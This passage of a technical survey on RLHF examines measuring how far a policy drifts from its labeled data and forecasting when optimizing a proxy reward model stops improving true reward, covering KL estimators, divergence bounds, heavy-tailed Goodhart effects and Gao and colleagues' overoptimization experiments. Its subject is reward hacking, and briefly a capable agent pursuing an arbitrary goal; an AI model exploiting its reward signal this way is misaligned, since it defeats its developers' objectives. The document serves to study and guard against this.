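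The distance also depends on how the text is converted into numbers. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) computes it by training linear classifiers with many settings on half of the pooled data and keeping the lowest error on the other half. On reviews of four product types, one method of learning features from corrupted copies of the reviews made the types easier to tell apart, which increased the distance. Yet the same features raised the average accuracy of a linear sentiment classifier trained on one product type and tested on another from 76.0% to 80.2% across twelve pairs of types.

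The paper notes that this seems to contradict the theory. The bound can still hold, because better features can reduce the source error and λ by more than the distance grows. An alarm's readings are therefore not comparable if they are computed on different features. If a lab retrains its reward model halfway through a run and measures distance on the model's features, a jump in the reading may come from the retraining rather than the policy.

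### Kernel distances

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores the similarity of two responses. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each sample to similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(source, source) + average k(target, target) − 2 × average k(source, target).

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model an AI provider is running, uses a kernel that is 1 when two agents make the same tool choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise. When there are few tools to choose from, this kernel can detect any difference between the distributions, given enough samples.

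The same kernel would be useless for long answers, because no two responses would match exactly and every average would be close to zero however different the distributions were. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead counts how many characters or tokens differ position by position. An added greeting would shift every later character and make two otherwise identical answers look unrelated. This kernel doesn't guarantee that every difference is detectable, but in experiments, tests using it detected fine-tuning, watermarks and reduced numerical precision. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that kernel distances come in units that are hard to interpret, whereas a classifier's accuracy is the share of responses it attributes correctly.

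### KL divergence from log probabilities

The basic estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy averages the log ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), over M responses sampled from the policy. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show that the estimate is correct on average and that its variance is the variance of the log ratio divided by M. A small sample can give a negative estimate, even though the true divergence is never negative, because the log ratio is negative for any response that is less probable under the policy than under the reference policy.

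Many training libraries use a correction by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that adds π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero under the policy, and the sum is never negative. In a small experiment with a table of outcomes, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that the correction reduced the error. Another popular estimate, based on the squared log ratio, did well with few samples but stayed biased no matter how many were added.

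Amini and colleagues found the correction far less reliable for a real language model. They trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, which moved it 6.76 nats from the original model. With one response per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. The corrected estimate had a standard deviation of 2.54, and numerical errors lowered its average to 6.28. The cause is the occasional negative review, which the trained model rarely writes but which was likely under the original model. If a response is e¹⁰ times as probable under the original model as under the trained one, the correction adds about 22,000 to a log ratio of −10. The two findings are compatible if the correction helps only while the policies remain close, but an alarm has to work when they are far apart.

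Their own estimator uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one sampled. At each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then sums these over the response. The standard deviation fell to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. The estimate also cannot be negative.

All these estimates require responses from the current policy, so scoring the old labeled responses under both models is not a substitute. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which covers one implementation of Schulman's correction, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. A developer could therefore mistake it for a valid estimate. Reweighting the old responses by their probability ratios is correct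 in principle, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that the ratios for whole responses vary enormously when responses are long.

Public preference datasets lack the probabilities needed to measure the policy's KL divergence from the labeled distribution this way. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses a classifier to estimate the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two distributions. If the samples are equal in size and the classifier gives a response probability p of coming from the policy, then p/(1 − p) estimates how many times as probable the response is under the policy as in the labeled data. The average of log[p/(1 − p)] over policy responses estimates the KL divergence. In the paper's simulations, tests based on these probabilities detected differences more often than tests based on accuracy, which ignore how confident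 each prediction is.

A classifier can estimate the divergence only where the two samples overlap. One of Stiennon and colleagues' policies reached a KL of 18 nats from its reference policy. At that divergence, a typical response from the policy is about 66 million times as probable under the policy as under the reference. A sample of 10,000 labeled responses is unlikely to include anything like it. The classifier would then separate the samples perfectly, and the estimated KL would depend on how overconfident its training allows it to be. Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues say that estimating such divergences from samples is provably hard without strong assumptions about the distributions.

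### Choices that change the answer

A classifier trained on raw text may rely on differences that don't affect the reward model. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found a similar problem with image generators. A classifier trained on raw pixels could distinguish every generator's images from real photographs almost perfectly, whatever their quality, because all the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. When the researchers instead used features from a network trained on natural photographs, they got rankings that they thought could help choose between generators.

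Language model outputs have similar identifying features. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished a Qwen model's responses from those of the same model before instruction training with 96.8% accuracy. In comparisons between model families, shuffling the words of each response hardly reduced accuracy, so word choice carried much of the signal. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type reduced accuracy in telling four models apart only from 96.3% to 91.4%. A policy that has only come to use a few phrases more often could therefore appear very far from the labeled data.

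Measuring distance on the reward model's internal features excludes differences that cannot affect its score. Some alarms use these features with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the average labeled one relative to the features' normal spread. But the features may also omit differences that people care about, as the earlier example with merged inputs showed. A developer could measure distance on both the raw text and the features. If the distance is large on the text but small on the features, the policy has changed in ways that the features don't capture, and only people can judge whether those changes matter.

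A classifier's capacity can affect its accuracy as much as the shift does. On the same responses from four models without instruction training, Sun and colleagues got 66.0% accuracy with BERT, a language model from 2018, and 87.3% with a more recent one. Accuracy also rose with more training data, up to about 10,000 responses per model, and with longer excerpts, up to about 256 tokens. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant gain from more flexible classifiers, but their data was much simpler. Comparisons across checkpoints should therefore use the same classifier, sample size and maximum length. Otherwise, a lab that upgrades its classifier may mistake the gain in accuracy for a shift in the policy.

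The estimate also depends on the prompts. If the labeled data consists of Reddit posts and the policy is answering programming questions, a classifier can separate the samples by topic even if the policy has not changed. Sun and colleagues gave every model the same prompts. A developer can do the same by sampling the policy on the labeled prompts, but the estimate then leaves out any change in what users ask. Measuring on both the labeled prompts and users' prompts separates the effect of the policy from the effect of the prompts. *DiFR* (2025) reviews tests of language model providers, including one that compares responses prompt by prompt, ranking one response from the provider against about 100 from a reference model.

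Matched prompts can lower held-out accuracy if the classifier reads the prompt along with the response. Suppose each prompt has one labeled response and one policy response, and the random split puts the labeled response in the training part and the policy response in the held-out part. A classifier that memorizes prompts will classify the policy response as labeled data, which can push accuracy below chance. Keeping both responses on the same side of the split prevents this. The wording of the prompt also affects how easily a classifier can tell two sources apart. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of language models' influence on academic papers, used BERT to tell which of two models had polished an abstract. It reports accuracies of around 80–90%, and for older models a long prompt generally made them easier to tell apart than a short one.

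Finally, the inputs can be single responses or pairs of responses, and pairs usually give a larger distance. Between best-of-2 and its reference policy, the total variation is 0.25 for single responses and 0.36 for pairs of independent draws, while the KL divergence exactly doubles, from 0.19 to 0.39 nats. Real labeled pairs are often not independent draws from one source. Many of the summarization comparisons included a human-written summary, and a classifier could recognize those pairs even if the policy's own summaries closely resembled the other labeled ones.

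### What happens as the policy moves further

Best-of-N is a good test of these measures because we can calculate its distance from the reference policy exactly. We assume that the labeled responses came from the reference policy and that proxy scores are continuous, so ties never occur. We rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). As shown earlier, a response at rank u is N·uᴺ⁻¹ times as probable under best-of-N as under the reference policy. We can calculate each measure from this ratio.

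The event whose probability differs most between the two policies contains every response whose ratio is above 1, which means every rank above u* = N^(−1/(N−1)). Best-of-N gives this event probability 1 − (u*)ᴺ, and the reference policy gives it 1 − u*. The difference is u* − (u*)ᴺ. Since (u*)ᴺ⁻¹ = 1/N, this simplifies to

total variation = u*(1 − 1/N).

The best possible classifier labels a response as best-of-N exactly when its rank is above u*. With equal numbers of responses from each source, its accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2, so its proxy A-distance is twice the total variation.

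The KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, as derived earlier. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio under the reference policy, minus 1. The squared ratio at rank u is N²·u²ᴺ⁻², which averages to N²/(2N−1) over ranks from 0 to 1, so the chi-squared divergence is (N−1)²/(2N−1).

| N | Total variation | Best possible accuracy | Proxy A-distance | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
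| 2 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 89% | 1.56 | 1.84 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 0.945 | 97% | 1.89 | 3.6 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 99.6% | 1.98 | 5.9 | 499 |

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same formulas in a different way and proves that all of them, not only the one for KL, are upper bounds when the number of possible responses is finite. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the KL divergence from the probability of the response that best-of-N selected. In their examples, this estimate was close to the true value.

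Total variation, accuracy and the proxy A-distance all have a maximum, and they approach it at small N. At N = 100, total variation is already within 0.055 of its maximum. On 1,000 held-out responses, the best possible classifier would make about 28 errors at N = 100, four at N = 1,000 and on average half an error at N = 10,000. An actual classifier makes other mistakes too, which could easily hide these differences. Each time N increases tenfold, the KL divergence grows by about 2.3 nats and the chi-squared divergence grows about tenfold. If gold reward peaks after a classifier's accuracy has levelled off, that accuracy can't be used to locate the peak.

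Lopez-Paz and Oquab had the same problem with image generators, whose samples the classifier separated perfectly from real images even though the generators differed in quality. They suggest limiting how sharply the classifier can separate the samples, or measuring how quickly it learns to separate them. Either approach could distinguish between checkpoints that a fully trained classifier separates equally well from the labeled data.

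The measures with no upper bound are harder to estimate without the models' probabilities. At N = 1,000, about 86% of the average squared ratio comes from the top 0.1% of the reference policy's responses. A sample of 1,000 labeled responses would contain one of these on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. All the measures increase with N, so the choice of measure matters for ranking values of N mainly because the estimates are noisy. For a policy far from its reference policy, KL computed from log probabilities is the most practical choice if the reference policy also produced the labeled responses.

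None of these formulas depends on how good the reward model is. Best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from the reference policy whether the proxy agrees perfectly with human judgment or assigns each response an arbitrary number. The selected responses are much better than average in the first case and no better than average in the second.

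## Theory linking divergence to the reward actually gained

The distance between two policies limits how much the average gold reward can change, though it doesn't measure the quality of the reward model. Several theorems use this to bound gold reward directly. These bounds are better for forecasting than bounds on ranking error, because ranking accuracy can fall while responses improve. Some of the theorems give an upper bound on the gain in gold reward. Others give a lower bound, which would make a better warning because a developer could stop optimizing when it dropped below zero. Every useful lower bound depends on an assumption about the reward model's errors.

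### The KL limit

The ceiling comes from a standard inequality in information theory. For any function f of a response,

average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of eᶠ under π_ref).

Let R be the gold reward of a response, μ its average under the reference policy, and K the KL divergence. Take f = t(R − μ) for any positive number t. If gold reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, the average of eᶠ is exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, so

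gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

A policy 2 nats from its reference can therefore gain at most two standard deviations of gold reward, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument for normal rewards. Mroueh proved that the same limit holds for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. No training algorithm can exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy.

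A policy that optimizes gold reward can reach the limit. If the developer optimizes a proxy, and the two rewards are jointly normal with correlation r, the policy that maximizes the proxy at a KL of K gains rσ√(2K) in gold reward. At the same KL, a proxy with r = 0.8 therefore produces four times the gain of one with r = 0.2.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper bound with an exact formula. For the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, the log probability ratio is r(x, y)/β minus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this ratio under the policy gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), and averaging it under the reference policy gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Subtracting one from the other gives

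gain = β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

A developer can estimate this gain before training, using only reference responses and their scores. But the gain is in the reward the policy optimizes. In an RLHF run, that is the proxy reward, which rises whether or not people like the results.

With a negative t, the same KL argument shows that average gold reward cannot fall by more than σ√(2K). This floor holds for any proxy, but it offers little protection. One of the summarization policies described earlier was 18 nats from its reference policy, which puts the floor six standard deviations below the starting average. Fewer than one in 500 million of the reference policy's responses would score that low.

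Developers can only partly check the assumption about tails. They can have people rate a sample of reference responses and look at the distribution, but a few thousand ratings provide almost no information about responses six standard deviations from the mean. Aouad and colleagues checked normality with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed toward low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, compared with zero for a normal distribution. A longer lower tail would weaken the limit on losses more than the limit on gains.

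### A limit set by the number of comparisons

The KL limit rises indefinitely, so it cannot explain why gold reward stops improving. Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. Their model has a fixed universe of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response has probability p of being admissible, meaning that it is a candidate answer. People compare M pairs of responses. The policy then picks an admissible response using the results of those comparisons, while the reference policy picks without any information about rewards and so earns μ on average. In this model,

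gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the limit derived above. The part with M follows from counting the responses that people have judged:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Nothing in the data bears on the others, so each of those has an expected reward of μ and contributes nothing to the gain.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a new prompt. The gain cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the amount by which the best of these beats μ, or zero if none does.
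3. The exponential eᵗᶻ is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the admissible compared responses. Its average is therefore at most 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2), which is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).
4. The average of Z is at most 1/t times the logarithm of that quantity, or log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof holds however the policy uses the comparison results, so a better method of fitting the reward model cannot beat the limit. It also covers noisy choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

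The limit grows very slowly with more data. At p = 0.001, it is 3.6σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 3 million.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws about eᴷ of the admissible ones at random and picks the best. For a fixed p and very large M and K, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The result requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons when p = 0.001.

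The factor p represents how much prompts overlap. If p = 1, every response could answer every prompt, so each comparison helps with all prompts, but if each response suits only one prompt in a thousand, most comparisons are irrelevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes from one prompt to another.

They advise setting the KL budget K close to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the available gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Following this advice requires a value for p, which can't be read directly from any dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 8.0 nats for p = 0.01 and 5.7 nats for p = 0.001. In their experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as √log M, but they fitted two free constants and did not estimate p.

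For any value of p, the summarization project's final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, went further than is useful under the model. The project used about 65,000 comparisons, so even with p = 1 the two limits meet at 11.8 nats. The extra distance may not have been wasted, because the model assumes that people choose pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, whereas the project labeled outputs from policies it had already optimized. Some of a policy's KL can also come from changes unrelated to reward.

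In the construction that reaches the theorem's limit, gold reward levels off as the budget grows. The proxy there is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so proxy and gold gains are equal on average. A larger budget can never reduce the gain because it only gives the optimizer more policies to choose from. The theorem therefore does not predict a fall in gold reward. The warning about overoptimization comes from earlier experiments and from the fact that real reward models do not compute that expectation. The theory can be used to estimate when further optimization stops being worthwhile, which may be well before it becomes harmful.

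### The chi-squared guarantee

A lower bound on the gain in gold reward requires some measure of the proxy's quality. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the correlation r between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's responses. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy but getting less gold reward than the reference policy.

Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled proxy reward u and the rescaled gold reward v, and let e = u − rv be the part of the proxy that does not track gold reward. Under the reference policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Let w = π/π_ref be the probability ratio. The average of e under the policy equals the average of (w − 1)e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product,

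average of (w − 1)e ≤ √[average of (w − 1)² × average of e²] = √[χ²(1 − r²)].

The average of e under the policy is also the proxy gain minus r times the gold gain. Rearranging gives

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The proxy gain is easy to measure. The correlation r concerns only the reference policy, so a developer can estimate it once, before optimization begins. With gold scores for 1,000 reference responses, the standard error at r = 0.8 would be about 0.01. People usually give pairwise choices instead of scores, but if the rewards are jointly normal and the choices have no noise, r = 0.8 corresponds to a ranking accuracy of about 80% on random pairs. The chi-squared divergence is the hardest of the three inputs to obtain because, as explained earlier, it is difficult to estimate from samples.

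We can see how informative the guarantee is by comparing it with the true gain for best-of-N, where we can calculate both exactly. Suppose the two rewards are jointly normal with r = 0.8. All gains are in standard deviations. The proxy gain is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, and the true gold gain is 0.8 times that. For N = 16, the proxy gain is 1.77 and χ² is 7.26, so the guarantee is (1.77 − 0.6 × 2.69)/0.8 = 0.19. The last column of the table uses a different guarantee, derived below.

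| N | Proxy gain | True gold gain | Chi-squared guarantee | KL guarantee for normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | −2.13 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | −12.7 | 1.47 |

The chi-squared guarantee is highest at N = 5 and turns negative at N = 22, only 2.1 nats from the reference policy. Stopping when the guarantee reaches zero would end optimization there, even though gold reward keeps rising for every N. The guarantee is too pessimistic because Cauchy–Schwarz assumes the worst case, in which the error is exactly proportional to w − 1. At N = 100, the resulting bound on the average error is 4.2, but the actual average is 0.9.

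The guarantee is even less informative at the distances reinforcement learning reaches. The chi-squared divergence is at least eᴷ − 1, which is about 66 million at K = 18 nats. With r = 0.8, the guarantee would then be roughly −6,000 standard deviations, compared with −6 for the simple KL floor.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee is never positive for any policy. They recommend the bound mainly as a training objective, in which a penalty on √χ² replaces the usual KL penalty. In their RLHF experiment, the reference policy had an average gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this average to 9.16, while training with the best strength of each penalty raised it to 16.94 for √χ² and 16.81 for KL. Choosing the best strength required gold rewards, and the advantage over KL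 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. A loose bound can still help as a penalty because a penalty only has to steer training away from bad policies and doesn't have to identify when the policy has become bad, as an alarm does.

A stronger assumption about the errors gives a much better guarantee. If e is normally distributed under the reference policy, the KL inequality from earlier applies to e itself. Its average under the policy is then at most √(2K(1 − r²)), so

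gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(2K(1 − r²))] / r.

This is the last column of the table, which stays positive and keeps growing because √(2K) increases far more slowly than √χ². Only the chi-squared version gives a false alarm, at N = 22, and the difference comes entirely from an assumption about the tails of the error. The KL version requires extreme errors to be as rare as in a normal distribution, whereas the chi-squared version requires only the variance of the error.

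### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when extreme errors are more common in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

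The proof constructs such a policy by making very high-scoring responses more common. Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A new policy raises this probability to 1% and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2 sampling. If these responses are no better than average, gold reward does not rise.

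KL divergence shrinks further as the policy moves further into the tail. If the policy instead assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to errors above a million, the average proxy reward again rises by about 15, but KL falls to 0.0003 nats. A developer who relied on a KL budget would conclude that the policy had barely moved. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the earlier case and 100 million in this one, so the chi-squared guarantee remains valid. But it would be difficult to use in practice, because a sample of 1,000 responses from the second policy would contain an extreme response only about 1% of the time, and without one the estimated divergence would be close to zero.

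The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL grow during ordinary training. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents this particular failure. A developer can bound the proxy by passing its scores through a sigmoid, but that may distort the objective if true rewards vary enormously, as trading profits do.

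The researchers also tested the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal for the smaller model but were ambiguous for the larger one. The researchers then searched for token sequences that maximized the larger model's score. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model's log probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain about 0.02 points.

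These results are reassuring about those two models, but the tests measured the proxy's scores, not the gold reward needed to calculate its errors. Light tails in the scores make heavy tails in the errors unlikely but still possible. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Light tails are not enough to prevent overoptimization either. Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, as when the proxy is gold reward plus random normal noise. They doubt that independence holds in practice. In one of their examples without independence, gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact when gold reward is below −1 or above 1, and between those values it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore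 unbiased at every level of gold reward, and its errors are never heavy-tailed.

If we keep only responses with a proxy score above 1, their average gold reward is 0.74. With a cutoff of 3, it falls to 0.34, because most of the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors. This drop is overoptimization, and it occurs at a KL of about 3 nats. As the cutoff rises further, the average climbs slowly toward 1 without passing it. The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. With independent errors, the average would have grown indefinitely. To check for this kind of dependence, a developer would need gold scores for many of the responses that the proxy rates most highly, but a forecast is supposed to work without those scores.

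### Rare errors and coverage

Errors can cause serious damage even when every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a proxy is exact on 99% of the reference policy's responses but overrates the other 1% by 0.5 and gives them its highest scores. Its root-mean-square error is 0.05. Best-of-100 returns an overrated response whenever at least one appears among the 100 samples, which happens 63% of the time. The average error therefore rises from 0.005 under the reference policy to 0.32 under best-of-100.

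In this example, the Cauchy–Schwarz step is almost exact. It allows the average error to rise by up to 0.35, and the actual rise is 0.31. For jointly normal rewards, the same step at the same N allowed nearly five times the error that occurred. The KL and chi-squared divergences each have the same value in both examples, so neither can be used to tell which kind of error a proxy has.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turned this into general results about regret, the amount by which a policy's gold reward falls short of a better policy's. The results depend on coverage, C, which is the average of π*/π_ref over responses from the better policy π*. Coverage equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between π* and the reference policy. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on reference responses is ε, then for every algorithm there is some pair of gold and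 proxy rewards for which its regret is at least ¼ε√C. A low average error therefore does not ensure low regret. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, for example, regret can be at least 0.125.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret with two main terms. The first is proportional to C/N, ignoring logarithms, and shrinks as N grows because a good response is more likely to be among the samples. The second is proportional to ε√N and grows because more samples expose the selection to more of the proxy's mistakes. They also prove that regret grows like ε√N in some cases. The best N balances the two terms, so it depends on both C and ε.

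A developer cannot calculate C, because the better policy is unknown. They can estimate ε from gold scores for reference responses, but such a sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If the proxy badly overrates one response in 10,000, then 90% of samples of 1,000 responses will not include one. Best-of-10,000 would still find one 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

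One proposed alternative to best-of-N sampling uses a chi-squared penalty. A response's probability then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially with the score. For any fixed penalty strength, the method's guaranteed gold reward does not fall as N increases. On a set of school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then declined with N, while the new method's did not decline. The method reduces the need to predict the best N, but the best penalty strength again depends on C and ε.

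Collecting new labels during training avoids having to extrapolate from old ones. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze algorithms that collect a new comparison in every round, using responses from the latest policies. For one of these algorithms, they prove that total regret, measured on reward minus the divergence penalty, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward function, whereas Ackermann and colleagues assume that it cannot.

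### When unfamiliar responses are worse than average

Overoptimization has no downside in Aouad and colleagues' model, partly because unlabeled responses in the model are on average as good as the reference policy's own. A policy that picks one at random therefore loses no reward on average. In practice, reference policies have already learned to write sensible text, and most strings of tokens that they would never produce are worse than the responses they do produce.

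Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar model with the opposite assumption. An agent picks the course of action with the highest proxy reward. They define the danger using two baselines for gold reward. The first is the gold reward from behavior chosen with no information, which is usually useless but harmless. The second is the gold reward from fully optimizing an unrelated objective, which they assume is far lower. For example, an untrained robot falls over, whereas a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

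They then ask how much information the proxy must carry about gold reward for full optimization to remain safe. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. The second factor matters because an outcome that people have judged safe does not help if the agent cannot reach it.

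Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and that optimizing an unrelated objective gives about 0.01. The first factor is then 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be reached with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so providing that many would take over 2 million comparisons.

The result assumes that the gold rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this by grouping outcomes into cells with equal rewards, and they argue that the required information could still be enormous. A developer cannot check the independence assumption or measure either baseline in advance. The setting also fits an agent acting over a long period better than a chatbot writing one answer, and its optimizer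 has no KL limit.

With limited optimization, the conclusion reverses. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy combined with some strength of KL-limited optimization beats the best uninformed behavior. They call this result Goldilocks' law. Its only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem gives no formula for the right strength, so a developer would have to find it by measuring gold reward at different amounts of optimization.

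## Experiments with a gold reward model

Using a gold model in place of human labelers makes it practical to measure gold reward at many different amounts of optimization. The gold model first labels the comparisons that train a smaller proxy, then scores the responses of a policy optimized against that proxy. Researchers can score enough responses to trace the rise and fall of gold reward and test whether KL divergence predicts the peak.

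### The founding experiment

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the setup that later experiments followed. Their starting policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred. Of the 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 were available for training the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the other 10,000 were for validation.

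The researchers then optimized against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once reduced the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training once on 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data.

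### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in average gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β were estimated from gold scores. In the best-of-N formula, the term αd grows in proportion to √KL, the fastest growth that theory allows for normally distributed rewards. The loss term βd² eventually outweighs αd.

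Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β).

At the peak, the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gain in gold reward is α²/(4β). Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

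d = exp(α/β − 1).

Gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2), where the gain is βd. It returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times that divergence.

The predicted reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so a small error in the ratio moves the peak a long way. The coefficients in this table are invented.

| α/β | Peak for best-of-N | Peak for reinforcement learning |
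|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 nats | 403 nats |
| 3.6 | 3.2 nats | 181 nats |

Reducing the ratio by 10% moves the best-of-N peak by 19% and the reinforcement learning peak by 55%. Real coefficients differ between the two methods, so the table compares how sensitive the peaks are to the ratio, but not where they would fall for the same proxy.

Such an error may reduce gold reward only slightly, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. If the true ratio is 4 and the developer stops at 181 nats, the policy has 94% of the maximum gain. If the true ratio is 3.6 and training continues to 403 nats, it has about 90%. A developer who only wants a good policy can therefore tolerate a poor forecast of the peak, as long as the formula holds that far into training.

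### What the formulas predicted in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had results only up to N = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the later part, but they had chosen the formula by trying several on their full results. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the predictions at high KL much worse. Replacing log d with a power of d and an extra coefficient worked, but the best exponents were so small that the power law was almost the same as the logarithm.

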